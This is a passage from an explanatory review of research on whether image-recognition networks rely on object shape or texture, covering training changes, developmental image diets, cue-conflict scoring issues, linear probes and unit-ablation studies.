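| ResNet-50 | 19.5 | 28.4 | 76.6 | 70.7 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1 | 27.9 | 80.3 | 77.3 |

Centre crops raised shape bias in all four networks, at least partly because all four gave more shape answers. ResNet-50's share of shape answers rose from 11.7 to 16.3 per cent. Hermann and colleagues also raised the minimum size of the random crops in steps from 8 to 64 per cent of the photograph, and ResNet-50's shape bias rose as the crops became larger, as the explanation predicts. But every network trained with centre crops still preferred texture, so random cropping can only be part of the cause.

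Accuracy fell in every case, probably because random crops give the network many more different images to learn from.

### Colour distortion, blur and noise

Most photographs in large datasets show well-lit scenes, while people see objects in all kinds of light. Hermann and colleagues thought that training on more varied images might increase shape bias, and tested six alterations, each applied to half of the training images. Gaussian noise had the largest effect on ResNet-50, raising its shape bias from 19.5 to 30.7 per cent. Colour distortion raised it to 25.8, blur to 25.2 and an edge filter to 24.8. These alterations change an object's surface much more than its outline, so they make texture a less reliable cue.

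Two other alterations had little effect. Rotating the picture by a quarter or half turn left shape bias at 19.4 per cent, and blanking out a square ("cutout") raised it to 21.4. Cutout hides part of the outline, as a crop does, so if the crop explanation is right, cutout might lower shape bias. It did in networks trained with centre crops, from 25.2 to 20.3 per cent. But this is weak support for the explanation, because rotation, which leaves the outline whole, lowered shape bias in those networks to 19.1.

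Hermann and colleagues then combined the alterations that worked. Each row of this table adds one change to the row above (in per cent):

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Top-1, ImageNet | Top-1, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, random crops | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 15.3 | 44.2 | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 17.2 | 38.8 | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
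| + noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + alterations to 75% of pictures instead of 50% | 33.3 | 27.1 | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + three times as much training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

The last two networks prefer shape, although neither was trained on repainted pictures. The share of answers that matched neither cue was almost the same in the first row (39.9 per cent) as in the last (38.4 per cent), so shape answers replaced texture answers.

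The full combination lowered ImageNet accuracy by 5.5 points, but most of that loss came with the larger crops and the steps after them. Colour distortion and blur together added 11 points of shape bias without lowering accuracy.

Results on sketches again show that preferring shape is different from recognising it well. Colour distortion alone raised sketch accuracy by 5.7 points. The last two steps added 13.5 points of shape bias, but sketch accuracy fell slightly.

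### Training without labels

The ImageNet labels might also cause the texture preference. Many of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, which often have similar shapes and different coats, so a network has to learn coats to tell them apart. Hermann and colleagues trained networks in two stages, the first without labels, and these networks offer a test of this explanation.

Training AlexNet to recognise rotations raised its shape bias from 29.8 to 47.0 per cent, a larger rise than ResNet-50's. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.9 per cent after ordinary training with labels and 37.0 per cent after training with SimCLR, a method in which a network learns to represent two altered versions of a photograph similarly. The alterations, which include colour distortion and blur, can account for this difference on their own, because a ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues trained with labels and the same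 alterations had a shape bias of 40.4 per cent.

These networks still relied partly on labels, because the classifier added in the second stage learned from them. Hermann and colleagues also ran a test without that classifier. For each cue-conflict image, they found the five other images with the most similar activations and recorded which cue those images shared with it. In the ResNet-50 trained only on rotations, the match was texture for 42.7 per cent of images and shape for 3.3 per cent. The figures for the network trained with labels were 60.5 and 4.3 per cent. The tendency to group images by texture therefore develops without labels, though labels seem to strengthen it.

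### How much depends on architecture

The three CORnet networks all preferred texture, even though neuroscientists designed them to resemble the parts of the primate brain that recognise objects. CORnet-Z, the simplest, had a shape bias of 14.9 per cent. CORnet-S, which best matches measurements of brains and behaviour, had 20.3 per cent. CORnet-R, which has recurrent connections that feed a layer's output back into it, had 36.7 per cent.

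Replacing convolution with attention made little difference either. Hermann and colleagues measured a shape bias of 23.2 per cent in a ResNet-50 with convolution and 20.2 per cent in a version with attention, in which the weight given to each neighbouring position depends on its content. But the attention covered only 7 by 7 positions at a time, so the comparison did not test a design that relates distant parts directly.

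Hermann and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the training data matter most. Changing the images and training for longer together raised ResNet-50's preference for shape by 42.7 points, while none of the architectures they tried preferred shape after standard training.

Their description of the effects of architecture as "small" is harder to accept. With the same training settings and random crops, AlexNet's shape bias was 17 points higher than VGG-16's, nearly twice the effect of changing the crops for ResNet-50. With centre crops the gap was almost 22 points. In the comparison of training tasks, the odds of a shape answer were about 2.8 times as high for AlexNet as for ResNet-50. The size of each effect also depends on how much the experimenters vary each factor. They combined several alterations until the preference reversed, but did not search for a shape-preferring architecture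 in the same way.

The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that an ordinary CNN can come to prefer shape without a change of architecture, but that architecture strongly affects what it learns from the same images. "Data" is also an imprecise name for what changed, since all of these networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs. Cropping and altering the photographs are part of the training recipe, as is the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. In a separate set of runs, higher learning rates also produced more shape answers.

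### Training on images as an infant would see them

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, took the idea of degrading training images much further. Newborns see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour, and their vision takes years to mature. Lu and colleagues combined measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into a training schedule, the developmental visual diet (DVD), which starts with images as degraded as a newborn's vision and gradually makes them clearer.

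The schedule varies three things:

- **Sharpness.** The program blurs each image according to the visual acuity typical of the simulated age. For an image 224 pixels wide, vision of 20/600 corresponds to a blur with a standard deviation of about 9 pixels, and normal adult vision of 20/20 to 0.3 pixels.
- **Contrast.** The program splits the image into waves, from broad gradations to fine detail, and deletes those that are too weak. In two of the three main versions, the cut-off at birth is one ten-thousandth of the power of the strongest wave. It falls as the simulated age rises.
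- **Colour.** Each pixel is a mixture of its grey and coloured versions, (1 − S) × grey + S × colour, where S rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood.

They mainly trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34 per cent and an accuracy of 63.0 per cent. The mildest version of the diet, DVD-P, covers four months of development in each round of training. It raised shape bias to 70 per cent and accuracy to 65.0 per cent. DVD-B covers two months per round and raised shape bias to 83 per cent, but its accuracy was about 4 points below that of ordinary training. DVD-S covers one month per round, so the images stay degraded for longest, and it raised shape bias to 90 per cent. Shape bias also rose with ImageNet photographs and in eight other architectures. DVD-P's result suggests that a network can prefer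 shape without the loss of accuracy seen in the earlier experiments.

Lu and colleagues then trained networks with only some of the three changes. Contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73 per cent, while the full diet gave 85 in the same comparison. Sharpness alone gave 41, and sharpness and colour together gave 44. They infer that contrast matters most. They trained only one network per condition, but the gap of 32 points between contrast and sharpness is probably too large to be chance.

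The explanation for the gap is less certain than the gap itself. Fine detail in photographs usually has much less power than broad structure, so the contrast step removes a lot of fine detail as well. Unlike a blur, it keeps any detail that is strong enough, which will often include the edges of objects. The result may therefore mean that the best way to weaken texture is to remove faint detail and keep strong edges, whether or not infants come to rely on shape this way.

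Another control used the same levels of degradation in random order. The network trained in the normal order gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers in the middle and later parts of training, so the order has some effect beyond that of image variety. A reversed schedule would help show whether this depends on starting with poor images or on finishing with clear ones. The networks with ordinary training also received no very small crops, and their images already included some blur and changes of brightness, so the diet had an effect beyond that of several measures Hermann and colleagues recommend.

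Lu and colleagues used IllusionBench to check that the networks had learned more than the cue-conflict test measures. Its 6,874 pictures show scenes, such as a forest or a market, whose elements together form the shape of an object, such as a guitar. The ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7 per cent of the pictures, one trained on style-transferred images in 14.3 per cent, and DVD-S in 36.2 per cent. These results are better evidence for the use of global shape than a cue-conflict score, because the hidden object has no parts that a small patch could reveal. DVD-P identified only 16.4 per cent of the shapes despite a shape bias of 70 per cent on ecoset, so a high shape bias does not guarantee a high score on this test. However, blurring tends to make such hidden shapes easier to see, so training on degraded images may have prepared the networks for this particular test.

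The same test included large chat models, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, at 21.2 per cent. Lu and colleagues say that they explicitly prompted these models to find the shape, but in the prompt printed in their methods they only ask the model to choose one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A model that answered with the visible scene would have followed that prompt reasonably well, so the low scores are weak evidence that these models could not find the shapes.

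### Spreading out the pooling step

Another proposal takes much less computation and changes no weights in the convolutional layers. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) starts with an already trained ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, and dilates its max-pooling. With a dilation of 2, max-pooling skips every other position, so a row of three values spans five positions instead of three. Each later unit then draws on a wider area, which Sawada and colleagues expected to favour global shape. They trained only a new final layer for each of six small datasets.

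They scored each dataset by how little a picture changes when a program smooths away its fine texture but keeps its main edges. A score near 1 means that edges dominate. The last two columns give accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Edge score | Normal pooling | Dilated pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.999 | 54.5 | 53.6 |
| Silhouettes | 0.989 | 92.9 | 93.4 |
| Anime faces | 0.821 | 70.8 | 69.2 |
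| Traffic signs | 0.810 | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| Textures | 0.709 | 46.6 | 42.9 |
| Dog breeds | 0.699 | 71.5 | 58.7 |

Sawada and colleagues recommend the method for datasets with a score above 0.8. Results improved on two of the four datasets that qualify and got worse on the other two, and the average change was close to zero. Their claim of consistent improvements on shape-dominated data therefore does not hold for dilated pooling.

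Sawada and colleagues interpret the large losses on textures and dog breeds as reduced reliance on texture. They may be right, but dilation also gives the frozen filters inputs unlike those they were trained on, so the losses could instead come from damage to the network. Without a cue-conflict test, their results don't show whether the network shifted towards shape or lost information in general. They also tested a network trained on ImageNet with dilated convolutions from the start. Its accuracy rose by 3.1 points on sketches and 4.3 on anime faces, but fell to 45.0 per cent on dog breeds. The gains suggest that a wider view helps more when the filters can adapt to it.

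### Larger models and models trained with text

Since 2020, many image classifiers have used vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and combine information across them using attention. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier findings that vision transformers have a higher shape bias than CNNs by default. Other tests are needed to show whether they use the arrangement of parts.

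According to the same summary, CLIP, which trains a network to match pictures with their captions, raises shape bias further in transformers but not in CNNs. The benefit of training with captions therefore seems to depend on the kind of network, which counts against simply ranking data above architecture.

Gavrikov and colleagues themselves tested chat models that combine an image encoder, often a CLIP transformer, with a language model. They used the original cue-conflict images and put the question in two ways. In one, the model chose among the 16 categories by letter. In the other, it wrote a short description, and a program found the category closest to it in meaning. These are their results beside those of other systems:

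| System | Shape bias (%) | How it gave its answer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22 | One of 1,000 classes, mapped to 16 categories |
| CLIP transformer (ViT-L/14) | about 60 | Category name that best matched the picture |
| Chat models, multiple choice | 52.9–73.8 | Letter for one of 16 categories |
| Chat models, descriptions | 54.1–73.2, with outliers down to 38.2 | Category closest to the description |
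| ResNet-50 with DVD-S, ecoset | 90 | Median of the scores for the 16 categories |
| People | 96 | Click on one of 16 icons |

The chat models, which include GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, date from 2023 and early 2024. Newer models have replaced them, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. They do show that the strong texture preference of the 2018 networks is not common to all machine image recognition.

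Gavrikov and colleagues name only one kind of model that reaches human levels of shape preference, the generative classifier. It uses an image generator to work out which class name makes the picture most probable. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also describes generative models as leaning more towards shape, though how much varies widely between objects. The paper's purely generative model gave erratic answers only because its classifying layer had never been trained.

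Training with language may also move smaller image classifiers towards shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift, but it used new conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, so its results can't be compared directly with the others.

### Whether the scores are comparable

The table's largest contrasts, such as that between 22 and 90 per cent, are probably real, because scoring alone is unlikely to produce gaps that wide. Smaller differences are much less certain, because the number of possible answers can greatly change the measured shape bias. Kim and colleagues tested a large group of ImageNet-trained CNNs on the cue-conflict images. When the networks chose among all 1,000 classes, an average of 4 per cent of answers matched the shape and 21 per cent the texture. When only the test's own categories counted, the averages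 were 20 and 30 per cent. Shape bias calculated from those averages is 16 per cent in the first case and 40 per cent in the second, for the same networks and images.

The studies also differ in less visible ways. Hermann and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes within a category, which favours categories with many classes, such as dogs. Lu and colleagues took the median over the 16 categories instead of pooling all the images. If a network had a shape bias of 90 per cent in nine categories and 20 per cent in the other seven, its median would be 90 per cent but its average would be 59. They also compared their networks with chat-model results from Gavrikov and colleagues, who had collected answers differently.

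For large models without a built-in list of classes, the added classifier also affects the preference. Kim and colleagues fitted ImageNet classifiers to three versions of OpenCLIP, an openly available CLIP trained on about two billion captioned pictures. The three models showed no clear shape preference on the cue-conflict images, but all three preferred shape when tested with Kim and colleagues' own separate images for shape and texture.

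Even damaging a network can raise its shape-bias score. As Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of ResNets' weights, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, but shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. On the study's own images, the networks became worse at recognising both shape and texture.

With chat models, the wording of the question matters as well. Gavrikov and colleagues used a program to search for prompts that would push one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, towards shape or texture. Its shape bias ranged from 49 to 72 per cent, with no change to its weights and little change in how often it named one of the two cues. That range is about as wide as the spread across all the chat models in the multiple-choice test, so a ranking of those models could depend on the prompt.

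## Reading shape out of the hidden layers

A shape-bias score depends only on a network's outputs. If ResNet-50 classifies an image of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, it may have lost the cat's outline, or it may still encode the outline in a hidden layer but give it too little weight. Several studies have therefore looked for shape information in the activations. They found some even in networks that classify mostly by texture, though often less than a reader would conclude from their headline figures.

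### How a linear probe works

A linear probe takes the activations of one layer, z₁ to zₙ, and computes a score for each class:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

Each class has its own weights w and constant b, and the experimenter trains only these. The experimenter can train two probes on the same activations, one to classify the shape in each cue-conflict image and the other to classify the texture.

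A layer can encode shape even if no single unit represents it alone. As before, let S be +1 for a cat's outline and −1 for an elephant's, and let T be +1 for cat fur and −1 for elephant skin. Suppose a layer has only two units, with the values T + S and T − S, so that each unit mixes the cues. A probe that subtracts the second unit from the first gets 2S, and a probe that adds them gets 2T. For a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, the units are 0 and −2, so the shape probe gets 2 (cat) and the texture probe gets −2 (elephant).

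A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of a layer's activations, so it can miss shape that the layer encodes in a more complicated way. Researchers accept this limit because a powerful enough probe could compute the shape itself, even from raw pixels, so its success would be weak evidence of what the network encodes.

### Shape and texture in AlexNet and ResNet-50

Hermann and colleagues used the cue-conflict images to train linear probes on an AlexNet and a ResNet-50, both trained on centre crops of ImageNet images. The table compares the percentages for the probes with those for the networks' own answers to the same kind of image. Random guessing among the 16 categories would give 6.25 per cent.

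| Network and layer | Network answers shape | Network answers texture | Probe names shape | Probe names texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, convolutional layers | 19.3 | 32.1 | 77.9 | 65.6 |
| ResNet-50, before the final pooling | 15.7 | 44.9 | 66.2 | 80.9 |

The probes identified the shape about four times as often as the networks did, and the texture about twice as often. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because the probes were trained on cue-conflict images and the networks' own final layers were not.

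Shape became harder to read towards the output. In AlexNet, the shape probe's accuracy fell through the fully connected layers while the texture probe's rose. In ResNet-50, shape accuracy fell at the final pooling step, which averages each of the 2,048 feature maps over all 49 positions. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification layers remove shape information.

ResNet-50's design makes some loss of shape information likely. Its averaging step discards position, which matters for the arrangement of a cat's ears and paws but hardly at all for its fur. AlexNet's fully connected layers have separate weights for every position, so they could have kept the arrangement. The drop in shape information in AlexNet therefore looks more like something the network learned, but only a comparison with an untrained AlexNet could confirm that.

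### Photographs the probe had seen before

The 1,200 images come from only 160 object photographs and 48 texture pictures, so the same cat appears several times with different textures. A probe could score well by memorizing individual photographs instead of learning what cats' outlines have in common.

To limit this, Hermann and colleagues held out one photograph and one texture picture at a time in each of five splits of the data. The test sets contained 483 images on average, or 40 per cent of the total. This is the share one would expect if they held out one of the ten photographs and one of the three texture pictures in each category, and tested on every image that contained either:

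1 − (9/10 × 2/3) = 0.4

On that reading, only a quarter of the test images contain a new photograph (0.1 out of 0.4). The other three quarters contain a photograph that the probe saw during training under a different texture. A probe that recognised all of those photographs and guessed on the rest would score

0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 6.25 = 76.6 per cent

AlexNet's shape probe scored 77.9. For texture, only about one test image in six reuses a texture picture from training, so recognising those pictures and guessing on the rest would score about 22 per cent. The texture probes must therefore have generalised to new pictures, while the shape probes may have done so very little. So AlexNet's higher score for shape than for texture is not evidence that its convolutional layers favour shape.

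The probe can only recognise a photograph under a new texture by using information that survives the change, so AlexNet's activations must encode something about contours or layout. But that information could be as specific as an edge in the upper left corner. Scoring the probe only on images made from photographs it wasn't trained on would be a much better test of whether it had learned the shape of a category.

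Hermann and colleagues matched images by their activations, excluding any match made from the same photograph or texture picture. In AlexNet's last pooling layer, the match had the same shape for 10.2 per cent of images, the same texture for 12.6 per cent and neither for 75.8 per cent. This method counts all units equally, whereas a probe can pick out the few that matter, so the low shape figure doesn't rule out a small but readable shape signal. The results do suggest that neither cue dominates that layer.

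### Counting the dimensions for shape

In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) aimed to estimate how much of a layer encodes shape and how much encodes texture. They use "shape" to mean the object's silhouette, regardless of the object's class, a narrower definition than Geirhos and colleagues use.

They repainted photographs from Pascal VOC in five textures and arranged them in pairs. A shape pair is the same photograph in two different textures. A texture pair is two photographs of different kinds of object in the same texture. If a unit responds to silhouettes, its values for the two images in a shape pair should rise and fall together from pair to pair, which a correlation measures.

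The method for turning correlations into a number of dimensions comes from Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, write it with the average correlation over all units, r, for each kind of pair. In a layer with N units,

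shape dimensions = N × e^r(shape) / (e^r(shape) + e^r(texture) + e¹)

The last term is the residual, a baseline for everything else the layer encodes, with its correlation fixed at 1. The texture count has e^r(texture) in the numerator instead.

Islam and colleagues assign 349 of the 2,048 dimensions in ResNet-50's last stage to shape and 692 to texture. Those counts imply average correlations of about −0.06 for shape and 0.62 for texture. The exponentials of these correlations are 0.94 and 1.87. Adding the third exponential, 2.72, gives 5.53, and 2,048 × 0.94 / 5.53 is about 349.

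So the count of 349 comes from an average correlation slightly below zero, not from finding 349 units that respond to shape. If both correlations were exactly zero, the formula would still assign 434 dimensions to shape. Esser and colleagues saw something similar when they tested the method on coloured digits: it assigned 11 of 64 dimensions to colour in a classifier that ignored colour. They used the estimate to decide how many dimensions to give each concept in another network, and a rough relative size may be good enough for that.

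The correlation is negative because the two pictures in a shape pair never have the same texture. Suppose a unit responds only to texture. Its five values, one for each texture, add up to zero when measured from their mean. If one picture's texture gives the value t, the other four values add up to −t, so the second picture's value is −t/4 on average. The unit's correlation over shape pairs is therefore −1/4, not zero.

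This makes it possible to estimate what each network would score if its units ignored shape entirely and kept the same correlation for texture pairs. The last column gives that estimate, which assumes that the five textures appear equally often:

| Network | Texture dimensions | Shape dimensions | Shape dimensions if units ignored shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary ImageNet | 692 | 349 | about 322 |
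| ResNet-50, repainted ImageNet | 477 | 536 | about 394 |
| BagNet-33 | 825 | 284 | about 279 |
| BagNet-9 | 841 | 276 | about 274 |

BagNet-9 processes only 9-pixel patches, so it can't register a silhouette, and the 276 shape dimensions estimated for it are almost exactly what the formula gives for no shape at all. The estimate for the ordinary ResNet-50 is a little above its no-shape value, and the estimate for the one retrained on repainted images is far above it. The estimates therefore support the ranking that Islam and colleagues report, but not the idea that a sixth of ResNet-50's last stage encodes shape.

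The same correction matters for their claim that every stage encodes shape. They assign 12.5 per cent of the first stage's dimensions to shape in all the ResNet-50s they compared, but a layer that responded only to texture would score about the same. The networks differ only in later stages. With ordinary training, the shape share is 15.3 per cent in the fourth stage and 17.0 per cent in the fifth, compared with 17.7 and 26.2 per cent with training on repainted images. Retraining on repainted images therefore seems to change mainly the upper layers.

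Results from AlexNet partly support the drop in shape information measured with the probes. After ordinary training, AlexNet's shape share falls from 21.7 per cent in the last pooling layer to 18.0 in the second fully connected layer, while its texture share rises from 23.8 to 30.6. After training on repainted images, the shape share stays about the same between those layers, at 25.4 and 26.0 per cent. So fully connected layers can pass on shape information when the training images make it useful.

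Even a count well above the floor may reflect something other than silhouettes. The two pictures in a shape pair also share the object's position and size, the layout of the background, and the number of strong edges, all of which can survive repainting.

Oliveira and colleagues applied the estimate to 624 ImageNet networks, including many vision transformers. Networks with more shape dimensions had fewer texture dimensions, with a correlation of −0.91, and they interpret this as competition between the two cues. Much of that correlation comes from the method itself, because the shares have to add up to 1 and a strong response to texture also pushes the shape correlation below zero. A more informative result is that the number of shape dimensions, as a fraction of shape and texture dimensions combined, had a correlation of 0.66 with shape bias, although the two measures use different images.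 So the estimate tracks something that affects the networks' answers.

A count of individual units would be easier to interpret. In *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) counted the units that encode the content of single frames and those that encode movement in networks that classify videos. A unit counted towards a cue if its correlation for that cue exceeded 0.5, so it could count towards both cues or neither. The threshold is arbitrary, but with this method a cue that no unit encodes gets a count of zero.

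### Drawing the object's outline from the activations

Islam and colleagues also trained a small read-out of one or three convolutional layers to mark the object's pixels in a photograph, using only a frozen network's activations. One version separated object from background, and another also labeled each pixel with its class. This is a harder test than classifying the image because the read-out has to locate the object's boundary.

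The score is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region, divided by the number in either, and averaged over classes. If each region has 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 80/120, or 67 per cent. These are the results for ResNet-50 with the three-layer read-out:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Object against background | Class at each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 58.0 | 6.0 |
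| Ordinary ImageNet | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Repainted ImageNet | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| Trained for this task together with the read-out | 82.2 | 68.1 |

The ordinary network performed almost as well as one trained for the task, although ImageNet labels don't include the object's location. Islam and colleagues conclude that its weights contain almost all the shape and class information the task needs.

A read-out can draw an accurate outline without any information about shape. If it labels furry regions "cat" and grassy regions "background", the cat's outline appears where the two meet. Success on ordinary photographs therefore shows that the activations record where things are, but the read-out may be using texture to separate them.

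Repainted photographs are a better test because each has a single texture throughout. On these, the ordinary network scored 45.7 per cent for the object and 8.5 per cent for the class, while the network trained on repainted images scored 60.3 and 26.4 per cent. This is consistent with the suspicion that much of the success on ordinary photographs depends on texture, although the ordinary network may also have scored lower because it wasn't trained on repainted images.

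The gap between the object and class scores is poor evidence that a network can encode an object's silhouette without its class, although Islam and colleagues interpret it that way. Even a network with random weights has a gap of 52 points, because separating two regions is much easier than choosing among more than 20 labels.

Their comparison of stages is more useful. With a one-layer read-out, the object score was 44.7 per cent for the first stage, 59.6 for the third and about 71 for both the fourth and the fifth. The class score rose more slowly at first, from 4.6 in the first stage to 10.9 in the third, and then sharply to 50.9 in the fifth. Combining all the stages raised the object score to 77.3, so the earlier layers contain details of the boundary that are missing from the last one or hard to read there.

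Islam and colleagues also repeated the test at different points in training. After 10 of 90 rounds, the object score was 77.1 per cent and the class score 52.9, which they report as 97 and 88 per cent of the final scores of 79.4 and 60.0. But a network with random weights already has an object score of 58.0, so most of the final object score was there before training. The first 10 rounds provided about 89 per cent of the improvement over that baseline, which still supports the conclusion that what the read-out needs develops early.

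The dimension counts changed more gradually. At the start of training, the last stage was highly sensitive to texture. Over time its texture count fell and its shape count rose, faster with repainted images than with ordinary ones.

### Removing shape and texture units

Removing units tests whether something downstream depends on them. Islam and colleagues ranked the units of the last stage by how much information they shared across shape pairs and texture pairs, set the top ones to zero, and measured how well the trained read-outs still worked. As a control they removed units associated with the residual. They expected the network trained on repainted images to depend more on its shape units. These are the scores after removing 300 of the 2,048 units:

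| Units removed | Ordinary: object | Ordinary: class | Repainted: object | Repainted: class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 50.9 | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| 300 shape units | 61.6 | 38.0 | 58.6 | 25.8 |
| 300 texture units | 66.3 | 37.6 | 55.0 | 27.9 |
| 300 residual units | 62.9 | 40.0 | 62.3 | 30.1 |

The class scores differ slightly in the expected direction. In the network trained on repainted images, removing shape units lowered the class score by 2 points more than removing texture units did. The object scores show the opposite pattern, with removing texture units lowering the score more in that network and removing shape units lowering it more in the ordinary network.

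The differences between kinds of unit are also small compared with the damage from removing 300 units of any kind. When 100 units were removed from the network trained on repainted images, the class score was 37.1 per cent if they were shape units and 37.3 per cent if they were residual units. Islam and colleagues point out that this network lost more overall than the ordinary one. However, its starting score matches that of a three-layer read-out, while the ordinary network's matches that of a one-layer read-out, so the read-outs may explain some of that difference.

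In a related experiment, they kept only the top-ranked units and trained new read-outs on them. The ordinary network did better with its texture units, and the network trained on repainted images did better with its shape units. This supports their hypothesis more clearly because the new read-outs could adapt to the remaining units.

Neither experiment tests how the networks classify images. The removed units fed a read-out that Islam and colleagues had added, and ResNet-50's own final layer might depend on different units. Setting the same units to zero and recording the original classifier's class scores would have come much closer to showing what the network uses.

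### Training networks on cues under control

Nobody knows exactly how well shape or texture predicts the labels in ImageNet, so it is hard to relate what a network encodes to what helped it learn. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made images in which they could control how well shape and texture each predicted the label.

Their Trifeature images show one of ten flat shapes, such as a triangle, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. The shapes vary in position and tilt, and the textures are fine enough to identify from a 10-by-10-pixel square. They also used Navon figures, which are large letters made of small letters. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch to name one feature, then trained linear probes to read all the features from the upper layers. In the test images, the irrelevant features always had values that had not appeared in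 training.

First they probed networks with random weights. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they could decode colour perfectly, shape less accurately, and texture least accurately, though still well above chance. For the Navon figures, they could identify either letter with more than 60 per cent accuracy from an untrained AlexNet and about 25 per cent from an untrained ResNet-50, where chance is 4.3 per cent.

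A layer of random filters still passes on a good deal of information about its input, and a probe can find it. We therefore can't tell how much of AlexNet's 77.9 per cent accuracy for shape comes from training without testing an untrained AlexNet on the same cue-conflict images. The accuracy of all the probes also fell through the fully connected layers of the untrained AlexNet, so at least part of the fall in shape accuracy that Hermann and colleagues observed could happen without any learning. This would not explain the accompanying rise in texture accuracy.

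Training made the target feature easier to decode from the network and the other features harder. In a network trained to classify texture, for example, a probe decoded texture more accurately than before training and shape less accurately, but both stayed above chance. A network may therefore encode shape after training only because training did not remove it completely.

### When two features predict the label equally well

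Hermann and Lampinen next made the features correlated. If shape and colour match with probability 0.5, half the triangles are red and the rest have other colours. At probability 1, every triangle is red, so a network can solve the task with either feature.

When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, colour was almost perfectly readable after training. Shape was much less readable, and in two of the three AlexNet layers it was less readable than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label perfectly, shape was more readable than texture after training. In each pair, the more readable feature was the one that had been easier to read from the untrained network. The same order held in ResNet-50.

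ImageNet networks show the opposite preference, favoring texture over shape. The images probably explain most of the difference. As with the Navon letters, each shape's outline varies only in tilt, the textures are fine and subtle, and the training did not crop the pictures. The result therefore fits well with the view that convolutional networks have no fixed preference for texture and tend to learn whichever useful cue is easiest to extract.

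The result was less intuitive when one feature predicted the label perfectly and another matched it only some of the time. The second feature generally stayed as readable as before training or became less so. Raising the match made little difference until it reached 0.9, where the second feature became slightly more readable. So a feature can predict the label quite well and still become no more readable with training if a better predictor is available.

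### An easy feature against a reliable one

Hermann and Lampinen also ran an experiment without images that separately measured what a network encodes and what it uses. The inputs were strings of 32 binary digits, and the network had five fully connected layers. One half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half contained a difficult feature, which depends on whether exactly one of two digits is a 1. No weighted sum of the two digits gives that answer, so a network needs at least one intermediate layer to compute it.

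The difficult feature predicted the label 90 per cent of the time. They varied how often the easy feature predicted it, from 50 per cent, which is chance, to 100 per cent. To measure how much the trained network used each feature, they tested it on strings in which only one of the features still predicted the label. If accuracy remained high, the network was using that feature.

When the easy feature was unhelpful, the network relied on the difficult one, but it switched to the easy feature before the two were equally reliable. It already preferred the easy feature when that feature was right 80 per cent of the time and the difficult one was right 90 per cent of the time.

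The probes decoded the easy feature quite accurately from the last hidden layer even when it was useless and the network did not rely on it, but they decoded the difficult feature only when the network used it. More flexible probes with a hidden layer of their own did little better, so this was not just a limit of linear probes. A simple property of the input can thus survive in a network that does not use it, while a property that takes several steps to compute may appear only if it is useful for the training task.

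If this carries over to images, the kind of shape a probe reads matters a great deal. The position of a strong edge is easy to compute from the pixels and likely to survive in any network. How an object's parts fit together takes much more computation to work out, so finding it in the upper layers would be better evidence that the network had learned it for a purpose. The cue-conflict probes could have succeeded by reading edge positions alone.

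Hermann and Lampinen warn that an easy feature can dominate the comparison when networks are compared by the similarity of their activations, the approach that Kubilius and colleagues used to compare networks with people. A network trained to report both the easy and the difficult feature had activations very similar to those of a network trained with a perfectly reliable easy one, although the first network had learned both. A network could likewise encode shape information and still match human judgements of shape poorly.

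### From decodable to used

A successful probe shows that a layer's activations differ systematically with the variable, and that a weighted sum of them can detect the difference, at least for images like those in the test. For AlexNet and ResNet-50, there is good evidence that some information about contours and layout reaches the upper layers and survives a change of texture. The evidence that category shape does so is much weaker because photographs were reused, and none of these experiments separates global shape from local shape.

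To find out whether a network uses a feature that a probe reads, an experimenter has to change that feature inside the network and run the remaining layers. Take the network that computes S + 3T, and another that has the same units but computes only 3T. A probe reads S perfectly in both. For a photograph of a cat, S and T are both +1, so the totals are 4 and 3. If the experimenter changes S to −1 but not T, the first total falls to 2 and the second stays at 3. Both networks still classify the photograph as a cat, so the experimenter has to record the totals as well as the classifications to see that only the first network uses S.

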